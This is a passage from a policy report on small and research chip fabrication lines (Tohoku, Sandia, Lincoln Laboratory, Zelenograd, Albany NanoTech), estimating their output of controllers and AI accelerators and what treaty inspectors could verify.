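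occupancy = Σ(aᵢ × hᵢ) / (A × H)

Here aᵢ is the area of one machine, hᵢ the hours the company uses it, A the total area of all the machines, and H the hours they are available in a year.

This limit allows more use than it may seem to. If the facility had 120 machines of equal size, each available for 2,000 hours a year, 5% of the total 240,000 machine-hours would be 12,000. A company could have six engineers each running one machine all year without exceeding the limit.

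The formula also averages over the whole room, so a company that booked the only stepper for every available hour would use just 1/120 of the capacity, or 0.8%, while blocking everyone else who needed it. The review committee and the booking system have to prevent that, because the 5% limit would not. The limit applies to each company separately, and the published conditions do not cap the companies' combined production.

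The production route leaves a better record of what the facility makes than ordinary use does. The worksheet shows which machines a company expects to need and for how long, and the reports come from the company itself. But the conditions require companies to report only results and problems, not the number of wafers or chips. They also don't define when an improved version becomes a new product, which would presumably restart the three years.

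### Sensors, with the logic from elsewhere

Tohoku University counts about ten devices that users have brought to market with its support. That is one for every 33 companies, although many of the companies never meant to sell a device. The university does not publish sales or production volumes. The count includes devices that companies developed in Sendai but manufactured elsewhere, so it is an upper limit on the number of commercial products made in the cleanroom.

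None of the products the university names is a logic chip. One is a radiation sensor that went on sale just after the 2011 earthquake, which caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. Hamamatsu Photonics used the facility for an infrared laser that it demonstrated in 2017. A vibrating micromirror tunes the laser, which could monitor gases in the air.

The best-documented product is a pressure sensor from Yamamoto Electric Works, a Kobe company. It measures very small differences in air pressure, and its most sensitive version has a range of 50 pascals, about a two-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Yamamoto had never made a MEMS device when it sent an engineer to a three-month training course at the facility in 2010. The engineer's first prototype worked, and the company began selling the sensor in 2017.

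By then Yamamoto had moved development to MEMS Core, a company that grew out of Tohoku University. MEMS Core still made the sensor chips in 2018, and Yamamoto packaged and tested them in its own plant. But Yamamoto kept using the university's machines for experiments. *Fabrication of differential pressure sensor device* (Abo, 2016) describes a project there to try a simpler type of sensor, because the existing design was hard to make cheaply.

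A product like this needs very few wafers. METI Kansai's *マノスターデジタルセンサ QDP33* (2021), a catalogue entry from the regional office of Japan's economy ministry, describes a Yamamoto gauge with a chip 5 mm square and a price from ¥57,000. Ten four-inch wafers hold about 3,000 chips of that size. If all the chips worked, they would supply gauges worth ¥170 million, nearly as much as the facility's total income of ¥182 million in the 2016 financial year.

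Users can buy logic circuits when a device needs them. Tohoku University's *西澤潤一記念研究センター内の展示室紹介* (2025), a set of exhibition posters, describes Reisense, a start-up that makes touch sensors for robots. Reisense designs the circuit, TSMC manufactures it with a 130 nm process, and the sensor's mechanical parts are then added to the finished wafer. More than 90% of the sensors work. NIST's programme with SkyWater divides the work in the same way, but Reisense sells the result.

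The posters also show why nobody would choose to make the logic in a university. A touch-sensor chip that Tohoku's researchers made in about 1990 had at most 1,000 transistors, when companies could already put a million on a chip. Today the university offers to help users design integrated circuits and have a foundry make prototypes.

The facility's machines could probably make simple CMOS chips, though none of the named products depended on a CMOS process. An older list from Tohoku University includes furnaces for both types of doping, a stepper that prints 0.65-micrometre lines, an aluminium etcher and two ion implanters. These cover the main steps of Stanford's CMOS course. Stanford had to send its wafers out for implantation, but wafers at Tohoku might never have to leave the building.

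### Limits in the United States and Europe

Tohoku's permission to make products for sale is unusually explicit, but RIT's student factory also made chips for paying customers. In the United States and Europe, general rules about tax and public money discourage universities from going much further.

US universities pay no tax on most of their income, but they owe tax on income from a regular business unrelated to their educational purpose. Fees for research are exempt. Routine commercial work, such as ordinary product testing, does not count as research, so a long production run is more likely to be taxed than a prototype. If a university paid for its cleanroom building with tax-exempt bonds, too much private business use can also end the bondholders' tax exemption.

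While the government keeps an interest in equipment bought with a federal grant, a university generally may not use that equipment to sell services for less than private companies charge for equivalent ones. Without this rule, a subsidised cleanroom could undercut a small foundry that has to pay for its own machines.

The European Union has a similar concern. Its state-aid rules stop governments from subsidising some companies at the expense of others, and treat renting laboratory equipment to a company as an economic activity. A research facility's public funding can stay outside these rules altogether if such activity is a minor by-product of its research and takes up no more than 20% of its yearly capacity.

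| Rule | Limit | What counts towards it | If the limit is exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tohoku | 5% of capacity for each company | Making products for sale | The company breaks the conditions of use |
| EU state aid | 20% of the facility's capacity | All economic activity, including equipment rental | Part of the public funding comes under state-aid rules |
| US tax-exempt bonds | 5% for private universities, 10% for public ones | Private business use of what the bonds paid for, with exceptions for some research | The bonds may lose their tax exemption |

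The European and US limits are financial, and neither forbids anyone to make a chip. A European university could exceed 20% if it kept separate accounts and charged companies properly. The limits also don't depend on what the chips do, so a company making pressure sensors would use up the same allowance as one making unsanctioned controllers.

A facility's research mission and limited tool time can restrict commercial production even where the law allows it. NSF asks the sites in its new programme to accept any research project of merit, and repeating a finished recipe barely counts as research. A production run also needs the same machines week after week. Waterloo has only one metal etcher, so one regular commercial customer could displace many students.

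### What holds output down

The 5% limit would still let a company make many small chips. If a CMOS lot of ten wafers takes 240 machine-hours, the company's 12,000 hours would be enough for 50 lots, or 500 wafers a year, the same as the output of RIT's factory. At 40 working copies per four-inch wafer, the estimate used earlier for a 2-micrometre process, the company could make 20,000 licence-checking circuits a year, or 60,000 over its three years. It would first need a reliable CMOS process, and it would have to persuade the university that a simple controller was a joint development worth improving.

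Labour is a tighter limit. Unlike a foundry, the facility processes wafers for users only when they can't easily do the work themselves or send it elsewhere, so a company that wants 500 wafers a year has to keep about six trained engineers in Sendai. A factory spreads its engineers' wages over far more wafers.

User fees totaled about ¥129 million in the 2016 financial year. At ¥150,000 a week, that would pay for about 860 weeks of work by visiting companies, equivalent to about 17 companies in the cleanroom at any time. If they had spent all those weeks making CMOS lots, at six weeks per lot, they would have finished about 140 lots, or 1,400 wafers.

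Six weeks at the average rate costs ¥600,000 to ¥1.2 million, or ¥1,500 to ¥3,000 for each of the 400 working controllers in a lot, not counting masks or the engineer's salary. That cost is small for a gauge that sells for ¥57,000 but too high for an ordinary controller.

Successful products also tend to leave the facility. Totsu and colleagues want companies to move smoothly from development to production in the Sendai area, and the three-year limit encourages this move. One place they can go is MEMS Core, which had about 150 customers according to Homma (2018) in *Development Services of MEMS-CORE*. The company takes about three months for work that uses existing techniques and 12 to 18 months for a device that needs a new structure, material and process. Even with that many customers and the university's help, MEMS Core took 11 years to make a profit.

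While a product is made in the university's cleanroom, the university learns something about it from the committee, the staff and the six-monthly reports. Tohoku's conditions no longer apply once production moves to a private plant, which is also when the number of chips is likely to grow.

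## State laboratories that make chips: Sandia, Lincoln Laboratory and Zelenograd

Tohoku University expects a successful product to move to a private plant, but production of some chips for US nuclear weapons stays at Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory in New Mexico that also designs and tests them. According to Sandia Lab News' *Pioneering trusted microelectronics for national security* (2025), companies cannot do the work because the orders are too small and the security requirements too strict.

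### Sandia's weapon chips

A nuclear weapon's electronics need radiation-hardened chips, which keep working in gamma rays and X-rays that would disrupt or destroy ordinary chips. Sandia makes radiation-hardened chips that help control a weapon's arming, fuzing and firing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for warheads, has no other source of chips with this level of protection, according to a 2020 audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, *NNSA Needs to Incorporate Additional Management Controls Over Its Microelectronics Activities*.

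Sandia makes the chips at the 350 nm node. Sandia National Laboratories' *Complementary Metal-Oxide Semiconductor (CMOS) 7 Radiation-Hardened Technology* explains that transistors of this size match one another more closely than smaller ones, leak less current and can work at higher voltages, all of which helps analogue circuits. Radiation is another reason to stay with an old node. Sandia staff told GAO that smaller nodes were harder to produce and that nobody had proved they could survive the highest radiation levels. Sandia also builds the transistors in a thin film of silicon on top of an insulator, which leaves little silicon for radiation to disturb.

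The process has 24 mask levels and five metal layers, while Stanford's course used seven masks and one metal layer. One type of chip takes more than 600 steps over about 26 weeks, according to GAO. In 2015 the factory ran 24 hours a day, five days a week. At that pace a wafer would go through four or five steps a day and probably spend most of its time waiting.

Testing adds more time. List (2022), in *Low Volume, High Mix R&D and High Reliability Production at Sandia*, describes what happens after the last layer is finished. Technicians saw up the wafer, package the dies and test every chip. They run each one under operating conditions to expose early failures, test it again, heat and cool it repeatedly, and test it a third time. They also sacrifice samples in tests that simulate a lifetime of service. A university team that needs one working processor for a paper can skip nearly all of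 this.

### Wafers started and chips delivered

Sandia's factory started 1,000 wafers a year when it still used six-inch wafers, according to *Microelectronics Overview* (Sanchez and Molley, 2016). That is twice the output of RIT's student factory, though each of Sandia's wafers needs far more work. TSMC can start 1,000 larger wafers in about half an hour.

At the density assumed earlier for a 350 nm process, 1,000 six-inch wafers would hold as many transistors as 11 H100s, or about 20 million copies of the licence-checking circuit. Sandia's wafers would hold fewer, because its transistors have extra contacts that protect them from radiation and take up space. The line still has enough capacity to make simple controllers in large numbers, but far too little to matter for AI accelerators.

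Sandia delivers far fewer than 20 million chips. Sanchez and Molley count more than 30,000 radiation-hardened silicon chips delivered by September 2016, and more than 150,000 parts made from other semiconductors, such as gallium arsenide, in a second factory in the same complex.

The later totals are harder to interpret. GAO reports that the complex delivered about 300,000 parts, of 43 types, in 2019. McCormick (2020), in *Microsystems Capabilities*, gives the same number for 44 types, 13 of them 350 nm silicon chips, without giving a year. The figure is more likely to be a running total than one year's output. Sandia counts a little over 46,000 parts for the 2023 financial year in Sandia News' *National Security*, and describes one delivery of 25,000 transistors as the complex's largest ever. Those transistors were not silicon, so at most about 21,000 of that year's parts were silicon chips.

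Weapons need few chips, and production is only part of the work at Sandia National Laboratories' MESA complex. Sandia's *MESA complex starts largest production series in its history* (2015) describes preparations, beginning in July 2011, for three weapon programmes that together needed ten types of silicon chip. Staff had to check off 1,000 items before production could begin. The first wafers started in October 2014, and the plan was to continue until 2018. Meanwhile, the factory kept making prototypes for other government customers. A Sandia manager told Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits* that it was "a low-volume, high-mix facility", which would also describe many university cleanrooms.

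### Changing the size of the wafer

Sandia moved from six-inch to eight-inch wafers because suppliers were withdrawing support for six-inch machines. NIST chose eight-inch wafers for its NanoFab for a similar reason. Unlike NIST, Sandia made chips for weapons and had to reproduce them exactly on different equipment.

The laboratory planned the change for six years. Between 2012 and 2019, NNSA spent $150 million to keep the factory running, including $123 million on equipment, some of it for the larger wafers. To avoid a gap in supply, Sandia made enough wafers in advance for the existing weapon programmes, then slowed the factory down in the 2018 financial year, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *MESA FY18 Accomplishments*.

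The conversion began in August 2018. By October 2019, workers had modified or replaced every machine that touched a wafer, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *National security chip plant gets an upgrade*. They tore down a wall to remove the old ion implanter, then raised the ceiling and reinforced the floor for its replacement. This equipment work was the first of four phases. Engineers still had to write new recipes, bring up the whole 350 nm process, and show that its chips were identical to the old ones. They expected to finish in 2021, after adjusting hundreds of interdependent settings.

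Sandia, a specialist laboratory with its own recipe and staff and a large budget, allowed about three years to move a 1990s process to a larger wafer in the same building. A university with the same equipment would still be years away from running that process.

Sandia now lists a working factory for eight-inch silicon wafers. A later edition of Sandia News' *National Security* reports that by January 2025 the factory had delivered 186 lots in a row on time or early and had halved its production times. If a lot typically took 26 weeks before, it now takes about 13.

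The next process, at 180 nm, should double the speed of the chips. In 2020, Sandia planned to start using it for weapon parts at the end of the 2027 financial year. The first product would be a field-programmable gate array, which no US nuclear weapon had used before. *Sandia's Microelectronics Commons Partnerships and Capabilities* already lists 180 nm alongside 350 nm as a production process. But the laboratory's latest score for the 180 nm process is four on a ten-point scale of manufacturing readiness, which normally means people can make the product in a laboratory, so weapon production is probably still some way off.

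Keeping even this small line open is expensive. In 2019, NNSA decided to spend about $1 billion over 20 years to keep the complex running until 2040. It had rejected a new plant that Sandia expected to cost $2.5 billion and take 14 years to design and build. Sandia has since secured budget requests for $30 million towards new cleanroom space for lithography machines.

### Why Lincoln Laboratory passed its process to a company

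Lincoln Laboratory is a defence research centre near Boston that MIT runs for the US government. It is separate from the cleanrooms on MIT's campus. According to the laboratory, about 60 technicians, engineers and scientists run its chip line in three shifts a day, five days a week. The cleanroom covers about 1,700 square metres, slightly less than NIST's NanoFab.

But the tools are much better suited to making complete chips. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Microsystems Prototyping Foundry* (2023) lists more than 100 process tools, including a full set for 90 nm CMOS on 200 mm wafers and 193 nm lithography machines. The laboratory calls the line the government's "most capable foundry". New York's Albany NanoTech has a more advanced research line, for 300 mm wafers, but the federal government does not own it.

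The 90 nm process goes back to the mid-1990s, when DARPA began paying Lincoln Laboratory to develop transistors in a very thin film of silicon on an insulator. The laboratory later made versions for extreme cold, high temperatures and radiation. In June 2020, it was transferring the radiation-hardened version to SkyWater, the Minnesota foundry that later made NIST's part-finished wafers, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Lincoln Lab transfers integrated circuit fabrication process to industry* (2020).

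The government wanted a lasting supply of such chips, and Lincoln Laboratory was a poor place to make them. Its line supports more than 40 programmes, with products from telescope cameras to superconducting circuits, and its staff adapt the process to each user's design. A long run of one chip would tie up machines that other users need, just as a regular commercial customer would at a university. SkyWater already had a 90 nm production line for chips with some resistance to radiation. It could also sell hardened chips to satellite companies and makers of medical scanners, so the plant would not depend only on orders for weapons and military satellites.

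The Defense Department was investing up to $170 million in SkyWater at the time, and it has since funded other companies in the same way. In July 2026, the Department of War (2026), as it now calls itself, announced $16 million for BAE Systems to expand production of radiation-hardened chips at 45 nm. Sandia still runs its own line because its most heavily protected chips have no commercial market, but in 2020 NNSA was talking to the Defense Department about using a commercial plant after 2040.

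Lincoln Laboratory's line matters more for AI hardware than Sandia's because its 90 nm process is four generations ahead of Sandia's 350 nm process. It should therefore fit about 16 times as many transistors into the same area. The transistors of one H100 would then take up just over three eight-inch wafers. If the laboratory processed 1,000 wafers a year, as Sandia did in 2016, those wafers would hold as many transistors as about 300 H100s.

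Like the earlier estimates at 350 nm, that comparison greatly overstates the computing power, and the laboratory would have to abandon its other programmes. But the figure shows how quickly a small line becomes more important as the node gets finer.

### Supervision by the customer

These lines are outside commercial industry, but the US government supervises them closely. It owns Sandia's factory, which a subsidiary of the engineering company Honeywell operates under contract. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) must authorise work before the contractor starts it or spends money on it. NNSA officials also meet the contractor every month and review progress twice a year, and the finished parts need NNSA's acceptance.

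GAO thought even this was too loose. Until November 2019, two officials who also had other duties were mainly responsible for overseeing Sandia's chip work. NNSA then appointed a full-time coordinator, but GAO still wanted an overall plan with cost estimates and performance measures. In 2018, the Energy Department's inspector general had criticised NNSA for running the $150 million upgrade outside the department's rules for large projects. Both sets of auditors were looking at money and schedules rather than for unauthorised chips, though tighter accounts would make such chips harder to produce unnoticed.

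The Defense Department has its own "trusted foundry" accreditation system. An agency called the Defense Microelectronics Activity examines suppliers and accredits each for particular services, such as design, manufacturing or packaging. Sandia, Lincoln Laboratory and SkyWater are all accredited. According to Sandia's *Rad-Hard Electronics and Trusted Services*, the laboratory's grade, Category 1A, covers both classified and unclassified chips. Lincoln Laboratory has the same grade.

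NCMS, a US manufacturing consortium, describes a project for another foundry that includes some of the preparation. The foundry first has to identify which departments, staff and processes will handle sensitive work. It then reviews how designs get from the customer to the factory floor, sets up secure data systems, and writes a plan to keep controlled technology from people not entitled to it.

People who work with classified designs also need security clearances. Sandia's complex is a secure site with more than 650 employees, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Capabilities Overview* lists "limited access control processing", which presumably means only selected staff can handle certain wafers. These controls are far stricter than a university's.

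Since 2010, Sandia has accepted designs from outside organisations for wafers that several projects share. A customer may do the whole design or leave it to Sandia, but US arms-export rules cover the design kit. The laboratory is supposed to avoid competing with industry, so it should turn away a customer whose chip any commercial foundry could make.

Sandia also runs a more open facility, the Center for Integrated Nanotechnologies, with Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory. Its cleanroom works much like a university's. McCormick counts more than 800 users and over 250 new projects accepted each year. Research meant for open use is free, and companies with proprietary projects pay the full cost. Outside researchers can apply to work at the center in person, but they have to work with Sandia's staff to use the chip line.

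The government's checks protect it from outsiders and from its own contractors. NNSA worries that an enemy might sabotage its weapons by tampering with their chips, and accreditation gives it some confidence that nobody has done so. But the government is both the customer and the supervisor, and if it ordered a chip that broke a treaty, the clearances and locked doors would help keep the order secret.

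### What a foreign inspector could see

Public sources list the process node, the number of mask levels, the yearly wafer starts in 2016, the factory's working hours and the weapons the chips are for. GAO also reports that the complex's two factories have about 375 pieces of specialised production equipment and that the complex's 2020 budget was $283 million. This is more detail than most universities publish, largely because Congress needs to check spending.

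An inspector allowed to walk through the factory could fairly easily verify the facts that matter most for AI accelerators without seeing any circuit designs. The inspector could tell from the lithography machines that the line could not print leading-edge chips, and the building's size would limit the number of wafers.

Inspectors would probably have no reason to enter Sandia or Lincoln Laboratory under the MIRI draft treaty, since both laboratories' processes are much coarser than its 28 nm limit. The United States could also veto a challenge inspection.

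Checking simple controllers would be much harder. A treaty that covered them would have to apply to 350 nm lines, and inspectors would need to know what each circuit did. The masks would show that, but at Sandia they may also reveal how a weapon works. Sandia releases even the radiation limits of its process only to "qualified inquiries". Exact counts of finished chips could also be sensitive, because they might help another country estimate how many weapons the United States is building or repairing.

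Sandia's production methods would complicate an inspection even if nobody wanted to cheat. Seven of the ten chip types in the 2015 production series started as base wafers, which the factory later turned into specific products. The factory also builds wafers early and stores them, so stock checks would have to include stored wafers. An inspector who examined a base wafer could not tell which product it would become, just as an inspector at SkyWater could not predict what a student would make from NIST's transistor array. Programmable chips would be harder still to inspect, because their function depends on a configuration that engineers load after the chips leave the factory.

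Inspectors might accept less than full access, such as counting wafers in and out without seeing the designs. This would limit how many undeclared controllers a laboratory could make, but could not rule out a few dozen, because one wafer at 350 nm has room for thousands.

### Zelenograd: the centre and the university

Zelenograd, a district of Moscow, has been a centre of Russian chip-making since Soviet times. It has the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC), a company that develops chip-making equipment, and MIET, a technical university. Western sanctions have made it hard for Russian factories to buy new chip-making machines, so the government wants domestic ones.

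The clearest link between ZNTC and MIET is a project to package processors. MIET's *Russia to launch packaging of Irtysh processors* describes a three-way agreement with Tramplin Electronics, the company behind the processors. MIET's packaging laboratory leads the research, and ZNTC is to assemble the processors in quantity at a new plant. The agreement is good evidence that MIET and ZNTC cooperate on this project, but not that MIET supervises ZNTC or helped develop its lithography machine.

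ZNTC developed that machine with Planar, a company in Belarus. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool*, it is Russia's first lithography system for 350 nm processes. It handles 200 mm wafers, prints a 22 mm square field, and uses a solid-state laser whose wavelength and power the companies have not disclosed. The machine had passed official inspections and was in integration trials in Zelenograd when the article appeared.

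ZNTC's chief executive, Anatoly Kovalev, said in an interview that sales have since begun, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production*. The report does not include buyers' names or the number of machines sold.

| ZNTC project | Reported progress | Still planned |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nm lithography machine | Passed inspections; sales begun in 2026, according to ZNTC | Not stated |
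| 130 nm lithography machine | In development | Production from 2027 |
| Electron-beam writer, 150 nm | In development | No date given |
| Packaging for Irtysh processors | Agreement signed | Assembly in quantity at a new plant |

None of these announcements describes a chip made with the new machine. The machine's 350 nm resolution is also weak evidence that ZNTC or a customer could make 350 nm chips. Stanford had a stepper with the same resolution, but its course could make working circuits only at 2 micrometres.

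US shared cleanrooms have had steppers like this for years. The one on MEMS Exchange's list has the same resolution and almost the same field size. A well-equipped university could already do everything the Russian machine does, so Russia's achievement is building it without Western suppliers. The machine is also less advanced than those Russian chipmakers already use. Tom's Hardware reports that the two main ones, Angstrem and Mikron, work at 250 to 90 nm on smuggled ASML machines. They might use ZNTC's machine for a chip's less demanding layers. It could also make power-control chips or some military electronics.

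ZNTC had expected to finish its 130 nm machine in 2026, but now plans to start producing it in 2027. The government's plan called for Russian production at 90 nm by the end of 2025 and at 28 nm by 2027.

The packaging project concerns much more advanced chips, but it does not involve making them. Each Irtysh die connects through more than 10,000 tiny copper pillars, topped with solder, that must line up with contacts on the package. MIET's researchers must also fit a thick metal lid that carries away heat, and replace imported materials with Russian ones that are still in development. According to MIET, earlier Russian attempts to package the processor never reached mass production. The dies almost certainly come from a much finer process than ZNTC's machine could support. They are probably foreign, since Russia's main chipmakers make nothing finer than 90 nm.

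A packaging plant could matter to an inspector even if it never processes a bare wafer. The MIRI draft also covers the packaging of AI chips, and a plant that can package a large processor might be able to package an accelerator. Its records would show how many dies arrived and how many finished chips left.

Foreign governments can learn less about ZNTC from public sources than about Sandia. Congress publishes audits of Sandia's budget and equipment, but most of what is known about ZNTC comes from the company and its partners, who have commercial and political reasons to announce success. Tom's Hardware suspects that ZNTC keeps its statements vague on purpose. Sales of the lithography machine would make this gap matter more. Western export controls work partly because a buyer needs a supplier's permission to get a good stepper. A Russian supplier could equip a 350 nm line, which is fine enough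 for simple controllers, without any Western government's approval.

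## Albany NanoTech: a shared research site with advanced industrial tools

A research complex in Albany, New York, has much finer tools than Lincoln Laboratory, which has the US government's most capable chip line. The non-profit NY Creates owns the complex, and companies and universities share it. It is the only US site described so far with equipment fine enough to develop a modern AI accelerator.

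The main line processes 300 mm wafers. NY Creates' *Infrastructure and Capabilities* lists EUV lithography and a full set of tools "capable of 7-5nm node CMOS development". The line runs day and night, with a stated capacity of more than 10,000 wafer starts a year for wafers that go through the whole process (full-flow), or more than 40,000 for wafers that go through only the few steps an engineer wants to study (short-loop).

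Ten thousand of these wafers have more than 30 times the silicon area of the NNCI network's estimated yearly output. TSMC can start that many wafers in a little over five hours.

The 10,000 figure is a capacity, and NY Creates does not report how many wafers it finishes. By its numbers, a full-flow wafer uses about as much of the line's capacity as four short-loop wafers. If short loops take half the line's time, the line has room for about 5,000 full-flow wafers.

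### Owners, tenants and university users

NY Creates leases space at the Albany NanoTech complex to companies, which do much of their research on equipment NY Creates owns, according to *Albany NanoTech’s Potential to Support the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The complex had about 12,500 square metres of 300 mm cleanroom in early 2025, seven times the size of NIST's NanoFab. IBM rents more than 6,500 square metres of offices and laboratories. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, has 80 machines of its own make in about 1,500 square metres of cleanroom.

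New York State has paid for many of the tools that companies use. It committed $300 million for equipment at IBM's AI Hardware Center, which develops and prototypes AI chips. Another $250 million went towards a materials centre run with Applied Materials, a US equipment maker. CSIS also reports that Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that wants to make 2 nm chips, was assigning 100 engineers to work with IBM in Albany.

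NY Creates had 856 employees in 2025, according to its annual review, *Accelerating Innovation*. The review lists a total of 3,000 scientists, engineers and other staff from industry, government and universities at the Albany NanoTech complex.

People who only want to use a laboratory tool follow a separate process. NY Creates' *Policy for Access to Academic Shared Use Labs by External Users* (2025) covers four academic laboratories in two buildings. The user's employer signs a contract with the State University of New York (SUNY), and the user's supervisor requests particular tools. Staff train the user, and the site's access-control office then grants access to the relevant laboratory. The policy requires no records except the emails about access and training.

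The four laboratories do not include the 300 mm line. The policy does not explicitly bar outside users from that line, but approval to use an academic laboratory does not give them access to the industrial tools. For training on individual tools, the policy refers to the rules of a separate 200 mm cleanroom.

Academics and students can still join industrial projects at the complex, but they may not run the machines themselves. According to a description from around 2010 on InterNano, a nanomanufacturing website, staff did all the imaging and wafer processing on the site's EUV equipment, and users received the measurements.

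### Who pays for the newest machines

In December 2023, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a $10 billion programme for the complex, with $1 billion from the state and $9 billion from companies. The programme includes a new building, NanoFab Reflection, and a High NA EUV machine from ASML. High NA (high numerical aperture) optics collect light over a wider angle, so they can print finer features. CSIS puts the machine's price at about $400 million and says NY Creates will own it.

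The federal government planned to contribute as well. In October 2024, the Commerce Department chose Albany for a national EUV centre and proposed to spend about $825 million on it. The operator would be Natcast, a non-profit created to run a new national programme of semiconductor research. Natcast (2025) celebrated the opening in July 2025. (The centre's name, the EUV Accelerator, has nothing to do with AI accelerators.)

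The next month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he was taking back $7.4 billion from Natcast, which he argued the previous administration had created unlawfully. The Department of Commerce gave responsibility for the national programme to NIST. Zhang (2025) cites unnamed sources in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* who said the department had cancelled funding for the Albany centre and two planned facilities in Arizona and California.

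Federal support in 2026 has gone to individual companies' projects at the site. In June, the Commerce Department finalized a $150 million award to xLight, which is developing a more powerful light source for EUV machines. xLight will build its prototype in Albany, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026).

In May, IBM (2026) announced a larger but less certain project, a factory for quantum-computing chips with a proposed federal award of $1 billion. The announcement was based on a letter of intent. *SCHUMER APPLAUDS MAJOR NEW IBM INVESTMENT*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer, places the factory at Albany NanoTech and says IBM will match the federal money.

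This change could affect oversight, because a federally funded centre would have given Washington a reason to set common rules for all its users. Conditions on an award to xLight or IBM would normally cover only that company's project.

### Developing a process and producing with it

Governor Hochul opened the High NA centre on 30 November 2026, after researchers ran their first wafers through the ASML machine. According to *Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs* (2026), the test confirmed that the machine's light reached a wafer and exposed the resist. Companies could not experiment with the machine until staff had qualified it, which the governor's office expected to take a few days.

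After qualifying a machine, a site still has to develop a working process. *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026) explains that a pattern that prints well in a trial must still survive all the other manufacturing steps. Even Intel plans to wait until 2028 to use High NA EUV in volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*.

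Albany's older tools are further along. NY Creates says it has a complete process flow for integrated circuits "down to the 5-7nm device node". That would let a wafer go through every step at Albany, but it doesn't show how many of the chips would work. A development team can learn what it needs from test transistors and small memory blocks, but an accelerator needs tens of billions of transistors to work together.

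The site makes finished customer designs at 65 nm, a less advanced node than those in its development work, using what NY Creates calls an established CMOS process. InterNano described a similar division around 2010, when the cleanroom could develop 15 nm features but made small batches of hardware at more mature nodes such as 65 nm. Development has since advanced by several generations, but the advertised customer process is still 65 nm.

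If density doubles with each generation, a 65 nm chip has about 1.6 million transistors per square millimetre. The transistors of one H100 would then fill nearly three-quarters of a 300 mm wafer, so ten thousand wafers would hold as many transistors as about 14,000 H100s, before losses to defects. The chips would be much slower than H100s and would fall outside the MIRI draft treaty's 28 nm limit.

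Rapidus's engineers develop 2 nm transistors with IBM in Albany, but the company is supposed to produce chips in its own factory in northern Japan, where it must then make the process work. According to CSIS, the Albany line is meant to let companies refine a process before they invest in a factory.

Albany does make some chips for use, including all the processors on IBM's quantum-computing roadmap, which it makes on 300 mm wafers. But a quantum computer needs very few of these chips, and IBM's plan for a separate quantum factory suggests it does not want to depend on a research line for larger volumes.

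### An upper limit for accelerators

Suppose that everyone else stopped work and NY Creates used all 10,000 full-flow wafers for AI accelerators. Each die has an area of 8 square centimetres, about the size of an H100, and 60 of them fit on a wafer. The line would then produce 600,000 dies a year. The exponential yield formula gives the number that work:

| Fatal defects per cm² (assumed) | Yield | Working dies a year | Wafers needed for 16 working dies |
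|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 270,000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 11,000 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 200 | 800 |

A mature commercial process might achieve the lowest of these defect densities. A process still in development could easily be worse than the highest.

The estimated yield also depends on how defects are spread. If their density varies from wafer to wafer as described earlier, the yield at an average of 0.5 defects is 20%, or 120,000 working dies. No published defect density for Albany's 7 or 5 nm work narrows this range.

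Even 11,000 accelerators would be nearly 700 times the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft allows outside declared buildings. If they performed like H100s and someone connected them in a data centre, they could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a day.

### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation assumes a stable process, which takes many runs of the same recipe to achieve. A wafer can take three months to finish, so engineers might learn the full result of a change only a few times a year. Albany's other users come to try new materials and machines. InterNano described researchers bringing graphene, a form of carbon, into the main cleanroom and having to work out how to stop it contaminating other wafers. NY Creates tracks its wafers and uses industrial control methods, which helps.

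A modern accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and sits right beside the processor. An H100 uses five stacks, so 11,000 similar accelerators would need 55,000. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in large quantities. Micron is one of Albany's partners, but the memory factory it is building elsewhere in New York will not produce its first wafers until 2030. A designer could avoid external memory by storing data on the processor itself, as some commercial AI chips do, but a large model would then have to be spread over many more dies.

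The dies and memory also have to go into a package with very fine wiring between them. Researchers at Albany have long worked on stacking and joining chips, and NY Creates has a separate packaging facility with about 1,100 square metres of cleanroom, but it has not announced a line that packages accelerators in quantity. The federal programme had assigned its advanced packaging line to Arizona State University, but that facility was among those that lost their funding.

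Each new design needs its own masks, often dozens for an advanced chip, and only a few companies can make EUV masks. The new High NA machine exposes about 4.3 square centimetres at a time, half as much as a standard EUV machine, so an 8 square centimetre die would have to be printed in two halves that join exactly. NY Creates has joined an industry initiative on 12-inch masks, which could hold the pattern for a larger exposure than today's six-inch masks. Until the larger masks are available, the standard EUV machines are more practical for an accelerator of this size.

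Finally, the site's machines depend on their makers for spare parts, software and specialist repairs. SUNY (2022) says that the four largest equipment companies, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron, ASML and Lam Research, keep advanced tools and research teams at the site. If ASML withdrew its support, NY Creates could probably keep an EUV machine running for a while, but it could not count on finishing a year's production.

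These obstacles matter less for a handful of chips. Sixteen accelerators would need only 80 memory stacks, and a skilled team might package them with hand-operated equipment. The team would still need the masks and, above all, a working process.

### The European equivalents

Europe has two similar research centres, but CSIS says that only imec has public research facilities on Albany's scale. Imec began in 1984 with only government money, but by 2024 industry provided 75% of its budget, according to Zhang. It hosts NanoIC, an EU-backed pilot line for processes beyond 2 nm.

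CEA-Leti, a French state research institute in Grenoble, leads FAMES, another EU-backed pilot line. FAMES is developing 10 nm and 7 nm transistors in a thin film of silicon on an insulator, the same general approach that Lincoln Laboratory uses at 90 nm. These nodes are well within the MIRI draft's limit, so both European sites would probably count as potential producers of AI chips.

Like Albany, imec and CEA-Leti exist mainly to develop processes that companies will use elsewhere, and accelerator production there would face the same obstacles. Imec's many industrial partners would make a large secret project difficult. But CEA-Leti belongs to the French state, which could order work from it more easily than an outside government could order work from imec.

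### Who would notice restricted chips

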